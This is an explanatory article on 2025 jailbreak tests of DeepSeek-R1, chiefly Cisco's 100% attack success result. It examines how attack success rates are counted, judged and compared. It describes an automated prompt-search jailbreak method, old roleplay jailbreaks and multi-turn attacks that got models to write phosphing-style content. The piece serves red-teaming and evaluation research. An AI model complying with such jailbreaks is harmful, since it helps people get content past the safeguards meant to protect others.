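# Third-party jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1 and their reception in 2025

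## DeepSeek-R1 and how a jailbreak test works

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its intermediate working at length before it answers. This helps most in mathematics, programming and science. In its release post, DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with o1, a reasoning model from the US company OpenAI. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it.

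Like most developers of chat models, DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Within days of R1's release, outside testers reported that jailbreaks worked on it with little effort. The best-known result is a 100% attack success rate from a team at Cisco, which *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also reports. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found R1 and its successors far easier to jailbreak than US models. It found the same for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an AI agent reads.

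Any such percentage depends on a string of choices by the tester, beginning with which DeepSeek-R1 to test.

### Which DeepSeek-R1?

"DeepSeek" can refer to a company, the models it makes or the chatbot that runs on them, as Bergmann points out in *DeepSeek*, an explainer for IBM. "DeepSeek-R1" is nearly as ambiguous, because a tester could mean the downloadable weights, DeepSeek's own service, or one of several smaller models that share the name.

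The weights are the model's trained parameters. DeepSeek started from its existing general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and added several stages of training. Its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that a late stage rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones. The resulting model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, according to *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*, NVIDIA's documentation for the copy it hosts. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines controls every setting, and no filter screens the prompts before they reach the model. The files also stay the same, so another tester can repeat the experiment years later.

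DeepSeek hosts the model as a service through a website, an app and an API (the interface through which other programs send prompts). The service can include safeguards that the weights lack, such as the filter that DeepSeek calls a risk control system. DeepSeek also changes the model behind the service. Liu and Jia (2025), in *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT*, reported that an updated model, R1-0528, went live on the website, app and API in May 2025. That August, DeepSeek switched "deepseek-reasoner", the API name that had meant R1, to the thinking mode of its newer V3.1. By April 2026 the name led to another model, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working in July. Reports of tests on "R1 through the API" therefore need to give the test date, and nobody can now repeat a January 2025 test by calling the same name.

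Other companies host R1 too. A test through one of them covers the weights plus whatever that host adds, which may be nothing.

DeepSeek also distilled R1, which means that it trained smaller models on material produced with the large one. The model card, *DeepSeek R1*, lists six of them, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Four started as Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two as Llama models, from Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples curated with R1, according to the copy of the card at AlphaNeural. A distilled 8-billion-parameter "R1" is therefore a Llama model with added R1-style training, and its jailbreak rate is fairly weak evidence about the 671-billion-parameter model. Testers use the small models anyway because the full one is far too big for an ordinary computer.

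Filters can also affect the results for models that testers compare with R1. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted in *HarmBench* that they could not remove the filters on the Claude and Gemini APIs, so they could not measure those models' own resistance directly. Comparing R1's bare weights with a filtered API mixes the effect of each developer's training with the effect of the filter.

### From a list of harmful tasks to a percentage

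A jailbreak test starts with a list of behaviours. A behaviour is one harmful task, such as writing a defamatory article about a named person, and a tester may attempt it with many different prompts. HarmBench, the public set that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, has 510 of them. Of these, 110 come with images, which leaves 400 for a text model like R1:

| Type | Number | What it contains |
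| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained harmful request |
| Contextual | 100 | A request that refers to a supplied background text |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected books or lyrics |

The mix of behaviours tested can change a HarmBench rate by tens of points, so a tester who reports the rate without naming the subset leaves out important information. When Mazeika and colleagues put the plain requests to Mistral 7B, a small open model of the time, it complied with 46% of the standard behaviours, 86% of the contextual ones and 7% of the copyright ones. The contextual tasks are also arguably more worrying, because their answers seem harder to find online. One of the researchers searched Google for ten minutes per task and found no answers for a sample of 20 contextual behaviours, but found answers for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older set.

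The tester then applies an attack. Some attacks are fixed templates that people wrote and shared online. In others, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. An attacker who has the model's weights, as anyone can with R1 but not with a closed model, can also use its internal probabilities to guide the search. HarmBench's first round covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models, so a low success rate under one attack is weak evidence of safety.

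The tester then sets the number of tries for each behaviour and runs the model. The results can depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. HarmBench's procedure always takes the most likely word, so the same prompt should always get the same answer and only a new prompt counts as a new try. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of at least 0.5 for R1, at which the model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. The limit on answer length also matters. HarmBench stops each answer at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods the cut-off alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, so a 512-token limit could easily cut it off while it is still reasoning. A tester therefore has to raise the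 limit or score the reasoning, and should say which.

A judge then decides whether each answer counts as harmful compliance. For standard and contextual behaviours, HarmBench's judge is a language model, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned on verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a validation set of about 600 answers, compared with 70% for a simple search for refusal phrases. For copyright behaviours, a program checks whether the output contains the protected text.

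Except in copyright cases, the judge counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the code has bugs or the harmful answer comes with a warning. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill. Under this rule, a 100% success rate on HarmBench does not show that any of the answers would have worked.

Changing the judge can reverse a test's result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping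 with it.

A judge's errors can also differ between models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two models each actually comply half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge wrongly labels responses "harmful" more often for one model than for the other, so the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%.

### Two ways to count

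The last step is to compute the attack success rate (ASR), a name used for two different quantities. Suppose a test makes *K* tries at each of *n* behaviours. Let J(i, t) = 1 if the judge counts try *t* at behaviour *i* as a success, and 0 if not.

Per attempt: ASR = (1 / nK) × Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

Per behaviour: ASR = (1 / n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that worked, while the per-behaviour rate is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked. With one attempt per behaviour, the two rates are equal. HarmBench's paper defines ASR per attempt, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count goals achieved, despite the name.

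Take an invented model on which every try succeeds with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. One try gives 5%. Fifty tries give 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The per-attempt rate is 5% in both cases. Here is the same sum for a few other values:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
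| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39.5% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | ~100% | ~100% |

Both ways of counting are valid. The per-behaviour rate matters more to a person who wants one harmful answer and has time to keep trying, while the per-attempt rate is closer to what a single copied prompt will achieve. But comparing one model's per-attempt rate with another's per-behaviour rate is misleading, and even when both models are measured the same way, the size of the gap depends on which rate is used. On a single try, the 20% model looks four times as bad as the 5% model, but after 100 tries the two are almost indistinguishable. Near the ceiling, a per-behaviour rate can't separate a model that complied at once from one that complied only after dozens of tries, unless the tester also reports how many tries each success took.

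The formula assumes that all behaviours are equally hard, which they aren't. Suppose each try succeeds 10% of the time on half of the behaviours and never on the other half. The average per try is still 5%, but fifty tries now give about 50% instead of 92%. Converting between the per-try rate and the fifty-try rate therefore requires the results for each behaviour. The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which is false for attacks that are adjusted after earlier refusals.

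Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that made this kind of comparison. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a well-known rival on the same Llama 2 model, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the rival had one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The effect can also be large within a single attack. In the Cisco team's paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues got a success rate of 34% on OpenAI's GPT-4o when they sent only the most promising prompt for each behaviour, and 94% when they sent every prompt that the same search had produced.

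Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and those errors are independent, then after 50 tries it will have counted the attack as successful on about 39.5% of the behaviours even if the model never complied. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and real errors probably cluster on particular behaviours, which would make the inflation smaller. Still, a judge that is accurate on single answers may be unreliable when one harmful verdict in 50 tries counts as a success.

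### Why plain requests matter

To tell whether a jailbreak defeated a working safeguard, testers need to compare the model's compliance rate under attack with its rate for direct requests (harmful requests put plainly, with no jailbreak). If a model complies with 80% of harmful tasks under attack, the attack defeated a working safeguard if the model complies with only 5% of them when asked directly, but there was hardly any safeguard to defeat if that rate is 78%.

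HarmBench includes direct requests as a baseline. In its 2024 results, two small open models complied with nearly the same share of the standard behaviours under an automated attack called GCG, 90.0% for Vicuna 7B and 90.5% for Zephyr 7B. But on direct requests, Vicuna complied with 21.5% and Zephyr with 83.0%. Zephyr's developers had tuned it for helpfulness and had not trained it to avoid harmful output.

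However, a jailbreak can also lower compliance below the baseline. One version of GPT-3.5 complied with 35.0% of direct requests but only 2.7% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates from the internet. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise such templates.

A fair comparison gives direct requests as many tries as the attack. If an attack needs 50 tries to beat a single plain request, most of its success may come from the extra tries. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unaltered. With one answer each, their stricter judge found no successes. With 100 answers each, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each to the same model, at a very high temperature, and reached a success rate of 83%. In an earlier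 study of those requests, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%.

A high rate for direct requests can also mean that the requests were not very harmful. Some of those 160 asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which Chouldechova and colleagues thought no reasonable reading of the providers' rules would forbid. In some categories of that set, models complied with more than 80% of the plain requests on the first try. Someone has to read the prompts to tell whether a high percentage reflects a permissive model or mild requests.

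## The Cisco test and its 100% result

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, the US networking and security company Cisco reported in a blog post that its researchers had jailbroken the model with a 100% attack success rate. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security start-up that Cisco had bought in October 2024.

The post gives few details of the attack and omits the number of tries per behaviour. Those details come from *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, a paper that five of the post's six named researchers released a few days later. Sabbaghi and colleagues presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper has only three sentences on R1, but it almost certainly describes the same test, because its figures match the post's exactly for R1 and for four of the five other models.

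### How the test ran

The researchers drew 50 behaviours at random from HarmBench. Cisco's description suggests that they drew from all 400 text behaviours, but according to Sabbaghi and colleagues they used only the 200 standard ones, which are self-contained harmful requests. The second account is probably right, because a draw from all 400 would have included about a dozen copyright tasks, and the summary in Cisco's post mentions six categories of harm, while HarmBench has seven, including copyright. If so, the 100% result covers neither copyright tasks nor the contextual tasks, which HarmBench's creators found harder to answer with a web search.

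The attack is an automated search for a prompt that works. For each behaviour, a language model with no safety filter writes a batch of 16 prompts. The program scores each prompt by how likely the target is to begin its answer by agreeing. A language model then compares the better prompts with the worse ones and writes feedback, which shapes the next batch. Fifteen rounds produce 240 prompts per behaviour.

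Computing the score requires the target's internal probabilities, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully disclose. For closed models, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead ran the search on three small open models: Llama 2, a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks, and R2D2, which HarmBench's creators had trained to resist attacks. They averaged the three models' scores and sent the resulting prompts to the target. They used the same procedure for R1, even though its weights are public, so R1's openness gave the attackers no advantage in this test and can't be why it did worse than GPT-4o.

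Prompts developed on one model often fail on another, so the number of tries matters a lot. When the researchers developed prompts on Llama 2 alone, sending every prompt from the search instead of only the most promising one raised the success rate on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from 50% to 96%, and had a similar effect on GPT-4o. They also sent every prompt in the runs behind the headline comparison. At the paper's standard settings, that means up to 240 tries per behaviour and up to 12,000 prompts per model.

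Cisco said the entire assessment cost less than $50, or under $1 per behaviour. It isn't clear whether this covers R1 alone or all six models, and it presumably excludes the time people spent checking the answers.

HarmBench's judge first marked each response, using slightly modified instructions that put more weight on detailed and relevant answers. Three jailbreaking experts then read every response that the judge had marked as harmful, and the researchers counted a jailbreak only if all three agreed. The experts saw the task, the prompt and the response, but didn't know which attack had produced the prompt.

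With 240 tries, a test without this check would be close to worthless. Even a judge that mistook only 1% of harmless answers for jailbreaks would, if its errors were independent, wrongly flag at least one answer on about 91% of behaviours (1 − 0.99^240). Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that HarmBench's judge sometimes makes this mistake. Their check can only lower the success rate, since the experts didn't reread the answers that the judge had passed as harmless. A false 100% would therefore require the judge and all three experts to be wrong about the same answer, so judging error is unlikely to explain most of R1's result.

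### What the 100% counts

Cisco defined its attack success rate as the percentage of behaviours for which the researchers found a jailbreak. A 100% rate therefore means that at least one prompt worked for each of the 50 behaviours.

R1 could have refused thousands of prompts and still scored 100%, because the test used up to 240 prompts per behaviour. But the post also says, more loosely, that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which most readers would take to mean that R1 complied every time. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that all of the jailbreak attempts had succeeded.

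How low could R1's rate per prompt have been? The first step is to allow for the small sample. Fifty successes out of 50 don't prove that the attack would work on every similar behaviour. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and its lower end here is the true rate at which a perfect score would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

p^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

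The interval therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. It applies only to other behaviours of the same kind, tested with the same attack, number of tries and judge.

If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, which is unrealistic, a 1.1% chance per prompt would be enough to elicit a behaviour at least once in 240 attempts about 93% of the time (1 − 0.989^240 ≈ 0.93). The published result is therefore compatible with any refusal rate from zero to almost 99%. The true success rate per prompt is probably well above 1%, since some behaviours are harder to elicit than others and R1 failed on all of them, but neither the post nor the paper includes that figure.

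The researchers charted the search round in which attacks succeeded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, but not for R1. They must have had the data to do the same for R1, which would have shown whether it complied at once or only after many refusals.

### R1 against the other models

Cisco compared R1 with five models from US companies. The intervals in this table use the same exact method as the one above.

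| Model | Cisco's post | Paper | Behaviours broken, out of 50 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 50 | 93–100% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 96% | 48 | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 43 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% | 32 | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 36% | 18 | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 56% | 13 or 28 | 15–40% or 41–70% |

R1 came last, but Llama resisted only two of the 50 behaviours and R1 resisted none. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally easy to jailbreak. Together, the models resisted 2 of 100 attempts. The chance that both resisted attempts would be Llama's is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.25. The chance that both would be R1's is the same, so the p-value is about 0.5. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time, so the result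 doesn't show that R1 is easier to jailbreak than Llama.

GPT-4o resisted on seven behaviours and R1 on none. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.01, which most researchers would call a real difference. The difference is not firmly established, however, because R1 was in five such comparisons, and a result this size is more likely to arise by chance in five comparisons than in one.

The choice of stand-in models also affects GPT-4o's figure. The attack succeeded on 78% of behaviours against GPT-4o with the hardened Llama 3 as the only stand-in, and on 94% with Llama 2. Comparing R1's 100% with that 94%, or 47 out of 50, gives a p-value of about 0.24. An attacker who picked the stand-in that worked best against GPT-4o would have found GPT-4o about as easy to break as R1.

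DeepSeek-R1's gaps to Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are far too large to be luck, whichever of o1-preview's two figures is used. The researchers probably used the same 50 behaviours for every model. If so, a test that pairs the results by behaviour is more suitable than Fisher's, but it barely changes the p-values, which become 0.5 for Llama and 0.016 for GPT-4o.

A larger sample would have helped distinguish the models at the top of the table. If the researchers had run all 200 standard behaviours and found the same percentages, the p-value for R1 against Llama would have been about 0.007. At Cisco's prices, this would have cost about four times as much, still under $200.

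Filters also complicate the comparison. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B without Llama Guard, the separate filter that Meta offers for it, whereas Gemini and o1-preview came with content filters that the researchers couldn't switch off. They don't mention any filter on R1. The two open-weight models, R1 and Llama, had the highest rates, but the test can't show how much of the gap between R1 and the closed models comes from the filters.

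The filters on Gemini and o1-preview were random, sometimes blocking a prompt and then letting the same prompt through, so the researchers sent a blocked prompt up to three times before accepting the refusal. This put the two models at a slight disadvantage because they faced more tries than R1 did, but they still resisted the attacks on more behaviours.

### Two figures for o1-preview

o1-preview was the early version of OpenAI's reasoning model, and the natural comparison for R1. Cisco's chart gives it a success rate of 26%, the lowest of the six. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported the same figure two days after the post, so it was in the chart from the start. In the paper the figure is 56%.

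The 56% is unlikely to be a typing error in the paper, because Sabbaghi and colleagues give it in their introduction, their discussion of the results and two tables. Cisco's 26% also does not match any other run they report. They tried nine combinations of attack and stand-in model on o1-preview, with success rates of 6%, 10% (twice), 14%, 16%, 20%, 24%, 30% and 56%. The other four comparison figures in Cisco's chart match the runs that averaged the three stand-ins, and for o1-preview that run gave 56%.

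Sampling chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. The two figures correspond to 13 and 28 behaviours out of 50, and a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time even if the researchers had drawn a separate sample for each.

Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the team ran a shorter search for the post than for the paper, or that it added the rule about resending blocked prompts in between. Cisco also wrote that it sampled the target models at temperature 0, but the paper notes that OpenAI didn't allow this setting for o1 at the time. The post is therefore wrong about at least one detail of the o1-preview run, unless Cisco had access that the paper's experiments lacked.

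The comparison between the two reasoning models depends on which attack success rate is used for o1-preview. At 26%, o1-preview is the most resistant model in the chart, and R1 is 74 points worse. At 56%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most resistant, and R1 is 44 points worse than o1-preview. Cisco's statement that o1 "blocks a majority of adversarial attacks" fits the 26% figure much better, since at 56% the attack succeeds on more than half of the behaviours. R1 is clearly worse than o1-preview either way, but 56% is the better figure to use because it comes with a documented method.

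### Gaps in the evidence

The most serious omission in both sources is how often R1 and the other five models complied with the 50 requests when asked directly. Without that baseline, readers can't tell from the 100% result whether the attack defeated a working safeguard or R1 would have complied anyway. Fifty direct requests would have added less than half a percent to the 12,000 prompts.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) recommends that testers report both the success rate and the increase over direct requests, and treats the increase as the better measure of robustness. Cisco's ranking is incomplete by that standard because it doesn't give the increase for any model. Llama's 96% and R1's 100% could come from models with very different success rates on direct requests.

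The researchers also tried only one attack on R1. On the other five models they ran two older automated attacks as well, PAIR and a variant of TAP, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop. Both use a language model to rewrite prompts after refusals, but without the score that guides the newer search:

| Model | PAIR | TAP variant | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
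| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 56% |

Llama and GPT-4o differ by 30 points under PAIR, but by only 10 under the new attack. Testing R1 with PAIR might therefore have shown whether it was about as vulnerable as Llama or more so. The researchers used R1 with PAIR only to write attacks on other models, and these succeeded on 16% of behaviours for both Claude and o1-preview.

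A 100% success rate for one strong attack is also less unusual than it sounds. In the paper's experiments on small open models, the new attack and the TAP variant both reached 100% on R2D2, which its developers had trained specifically to resist jailbreaks. Another attack reached 100% on Llama 3 8B. The researchers had direct access to those models' probabilities, so the results aren't comparable with R1's, but they show that a strong enough attack can reach 100% on quite different models.

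Outsiders can't check the verdicts on R1, because the researchers haven't published the 50 answers. Several readers asked for examples or a detailed procedure in the comments under Cisco's post. The paper prints some worked examples of the attack, and its code and R1's weights are public, so another team should be able to repeat the experiment. But repeating it would not show what the three experts read in early 2025. It is also unclear whether the experts and the judge read R1's long reasoning or only its final answer. This could matter if a model works through a harmful request in its reasoning and then declines to answer it.

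Cisco ran the test at a temperature of 0, which it called the most conservative setting, so that others could reproduce the attacks. DeepSeek recommends at least 0.5 for R1, so most users would never see the model at the setting the researchers tested. It's hard to say whether this made the attacks more or less likely to succeed.

At a temperature of 0.5, an attacker could resend a failed prompt and might get a different answer, but a prompt that works at 0 might sometimes fail. These two effects probably change the per-behaviour success rate very little, because there were up to 240 different prompts for each behaviour. They would matter more for the per-prompt rate, which the researchers didn't publish.

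### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells protection against the weakness it reported. On 15 January 2025, sixteen days before the post, Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense, a product for companies that build or use AI applications, with Robust Intelligence's technology at its core. The post describes the test method as similar to the one in AI Defense, and its summary ends by stressing the importance of "third-party guardrails", meaning filters from a company other than the model's developer. Cisco later used the DeepSeek result in a marketing e-book for the product, as an example of how cheaply its methods can find weaknesses.

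Some commenters on the post suspected a different motive, which was to discredit a Chinese competitor of US companies. Cisco's chart is fairly good evidence against this, since it shows Llama at 96% and GPT-4o at 86%. The company has continued to publish unflattering results for Western models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in Cisco's assessment of eight open-weight models, the highest attack success rate, 92.78%, was against a model from the French company Mistral. That test used multi-turn conversations. Cisco later tested 15 closed models, partly with multi-turn attacks, which had success rates between 7.89% and 88.30%.

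These results don't remove the commercial concern, because a company that sells guardrails benefits when any model looks unsafe, whatever its country of origin. The method addresses that concern better. An outside team supplied the behaviours and the original judge, the researchers drew the sample at random, and the experts who confirmed the jailbreaks didn't know which attack they were grading. The paper also went through peer review, and it leaves out the post's suggestion that cheap training had weakened R1's safety. It is therefore hard to believe that Cisco invented or greatly inflated the 50 successes.

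The method protects less against choices about what to measure and how to present it. Cisco's post led with the 100% result without giving the number of tries, and left out the baseline that might have made that result more or less striking.

The advice to buy guardrails goes beyond what the experiment tested. The paper gives some support for filters, since the attack succeeded on only 2% of behaviours against Cygnet, a hardened version of Llama 3 with a strict safety filter. But it succeeded on 56% against o1-preview, which also had a filter. The researchers didn't report a run against R1 with Cisco's own product, AI Defense, in front of it, so this test can't show how much the product would have helped.

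## Other tests by security firms and universities in early 2025

Between 27 January and 5 February 2025, at least five more security firms published jailbreak tests of what they called DeepSeek-R1, and several university groups reported results soon after. The failure rates ranged from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of that variation has little to do with R1, and some of the testers used a different model.

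### Distilled models tested as R1

Four of the tests in this section used only the smaller distilled models that share R1's name.

Qualys, a security company, ran one of these tests with TotalAI, a product it had just launched for testing AI models. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, introduced its subject as DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model", but the firm tested the distilled Llama version with 8 billion parameters, about one eightieth of R1's size. TotalAI sent it 885 prompts based on 18 known types of jailbreak, and it failed 58% of them, according to Qualys's judge model.

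Qualys also used TotalAI to ask the model 891 plain questions, and the model failed 61% of them, a slightly higher rate than with the jailbreaks. The questions covered 16 categories, including factual inconsistencies, legal information and overreliance on AI, in which a model can fail by being wrong or overconfident. A small model makes plenty of mistakes, so the 61% is a poor measure of harmful compliance and doesn't show that the jailbreaks made the model safer. Qualys didn't test a comparison model, so it's also unclear whether an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama would have done any better.

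Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried three multi-turn jailbreaks on one of the largest distilled models. DeepSeek's website ran the full model and could put a filter in front of it, so it might have responded differently, though Unit 42 wrote in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* that it had "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently". Unit 42 also described the bypass rates as high but published only examples, not the rates. The examples do show a jailbreak getting past a safeguard, since the model refused a plain request for a phishing email and then wrote one after a jailbreak. Palo Alto Networks sells tools that control how a company's employees use AI.

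In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the same requests to the full R1, its distilled 70-billion-parameter version and Llama 3.3, the model that DeepSeek had distilled R1 into to make that version. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that came out shortly after R1. GPT-4o judged the safety of the answers. The table gives the share that were unsafe, which is 100% minus the published safety rate.

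| Test set | Requests | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled R1 70B | Full R1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 5,694 | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% | 19.1% |
| Abuse of a code-running tool | 500 | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |

The distilled model did worse than the full R1 on two of the sets but 15 points better on the cyberattack set, so no simple correction can turn a distilled model's score into an estimate for R1. The distilled model also did worse than the original Llama on all four sets, which suggests that the extra training weakened some of Meta's safeguards.

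### Three firms on R1 itself

Enkrypt AI, which sells software that detects and blocks threats to AI applications, covers five kinds of test on R1 in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus for comparison. The firm gives the other models' results only as multiples, such as "11x", so their rates below are R1's rate divided by the multiple.

| Kind of test | R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
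| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% | 18% | 7.5% |
| Chemical, biological and cyber | 13% | 4% | 6.5% | 4% |
| Insecure code | 78% | 17% | 62% | 31% |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | near 0 |
| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | similar to R1 | 28% |

Enkrypt AI (2025) led its press release with the claim that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to generate harmful content. This is the largest multiple in the report, but the gap was wider for insecure code, where R1 was 61 percentage points worse than o1 and the multiple was only 4.5. For harmful content, R1 was 41 points worse. When the comparison model's rate is small, the multiple gets large, and a few answers can change it a lot. If Enkrypt AI had used 100 prompts for the harmful content test (a hypothetical number, since the firm didn't give one), o1's 4% would be four harmful answers, and two more would have cut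 the multiple from about 11 to 7.5.

The harmful content test used jailbreak prompts. Some wrapped the request in a story, and others changed in response to the model's replies. Enkrypt AI didn't name its judge, but the sample answers it published suggest a strict one. The harmful content example is an essay on terrorist recruitment that R1 framed as advice on countering it. The example for chemical and biological risk explains how mustard gas damages DNA, which is textbook biochemistry. The insecure code example is a program that stays in memory under DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, as many harmless programs did. If these examples are typical, the rates include many answers that would be of little use to an attacker.

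Holistic AI, which sells a platform for overseeing companies' AI systems, published a smaller but clearer test, *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025). The firm gave R1 and o1 the same 237 prompts: 37 jailbreaks, 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar topics. A model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and people checked the labels. R1 responded safely to 12 of the 37 jailbreaks, and o1 to all 37.

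The test used so few jailbreaks that R1's true failure rate on prompts like these could be anywhere from about half to four fifths, but the gap between R1 and o1 is still far too large to be chance. Holistic AI didn't point out that R1 did no worse than o1 on requests without a jailbreak. Of R1's 27 unsafe answers, 25 were to jailbreaks and two were to the other 200 prompts. All five of o1's unsafe answers were to those 200 prompts. R1 may have done slightly better on them, though a difference of two against five could easily be chance. These results suggest that R1 had a working safeguard but that well-known jailbreaks got past it.

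The third firm, KELA, sells a testing tool called AiFort. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), dated 27 January, includes screenshots of DeepSeek's own chat interface, so at least some of the attacks worked on the hosted service despite any filter it had then. The testers used jailbreaks from about two years earlier, including one that has the model play an evil character. They noted that the original wording of that jailbreak no longer worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They published no counts, so their post shows that old jailbreaks could work on R1 but not how often.

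R1 also produced a table of private details about OpenAI employees, which it had apparently made up, and KELA counted this as a failure. This is a real fault, but a different one from helping somebody build a bomb.

Older jailbreaks have continued to work on DeepSeek's models. The non-profit research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that in 2026 a publicly available jailbreak succeeded every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official API.

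Two more firms published high failure rates with less detail. Sauter's *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?*, written for Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools, reports failure rates between 57% and 78%, but only for R1's ten weakest topics and without prompt totals. AppSOC, which sells AI security software, reported a 91% failure rate for jailbreaks in *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* but said only that it had tested "a version" of R1.

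AppSOC's later tests are more useful because they compared R1 on Microsoft's Azure cloud with and without Azure's filters. According to Information Security Buzz, the filters cut the failure rate from 57.1% to 40% for prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions), but only from 96.7% to 93.8% for requests to write malware.

### The o3-mini comparison

A filter was a bigger problem in the best-known academic comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent 1,260 requests to each model and found 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). They tested the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 because the full model was too large for their server.

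An automated tool had written the requests in November 2024, three for every combination of 14 types of harm, six writing styles and five methods of persuasion. They fall between direct requests and jailbreaks. Some are in slang or full of misspellings, some ask the model to play a role, and some cite an expert in support. They also vary a lot in how harmful they are. One published example asks how to spread disease in a war zone, while another asks how technology companies have illegally tracked children, which a journalist might well want to know.

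The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify the answers and reread every answer it marked as unsafe or couldn't classify. They didn't reread the answers it marked as safe, so both totals could be too low.

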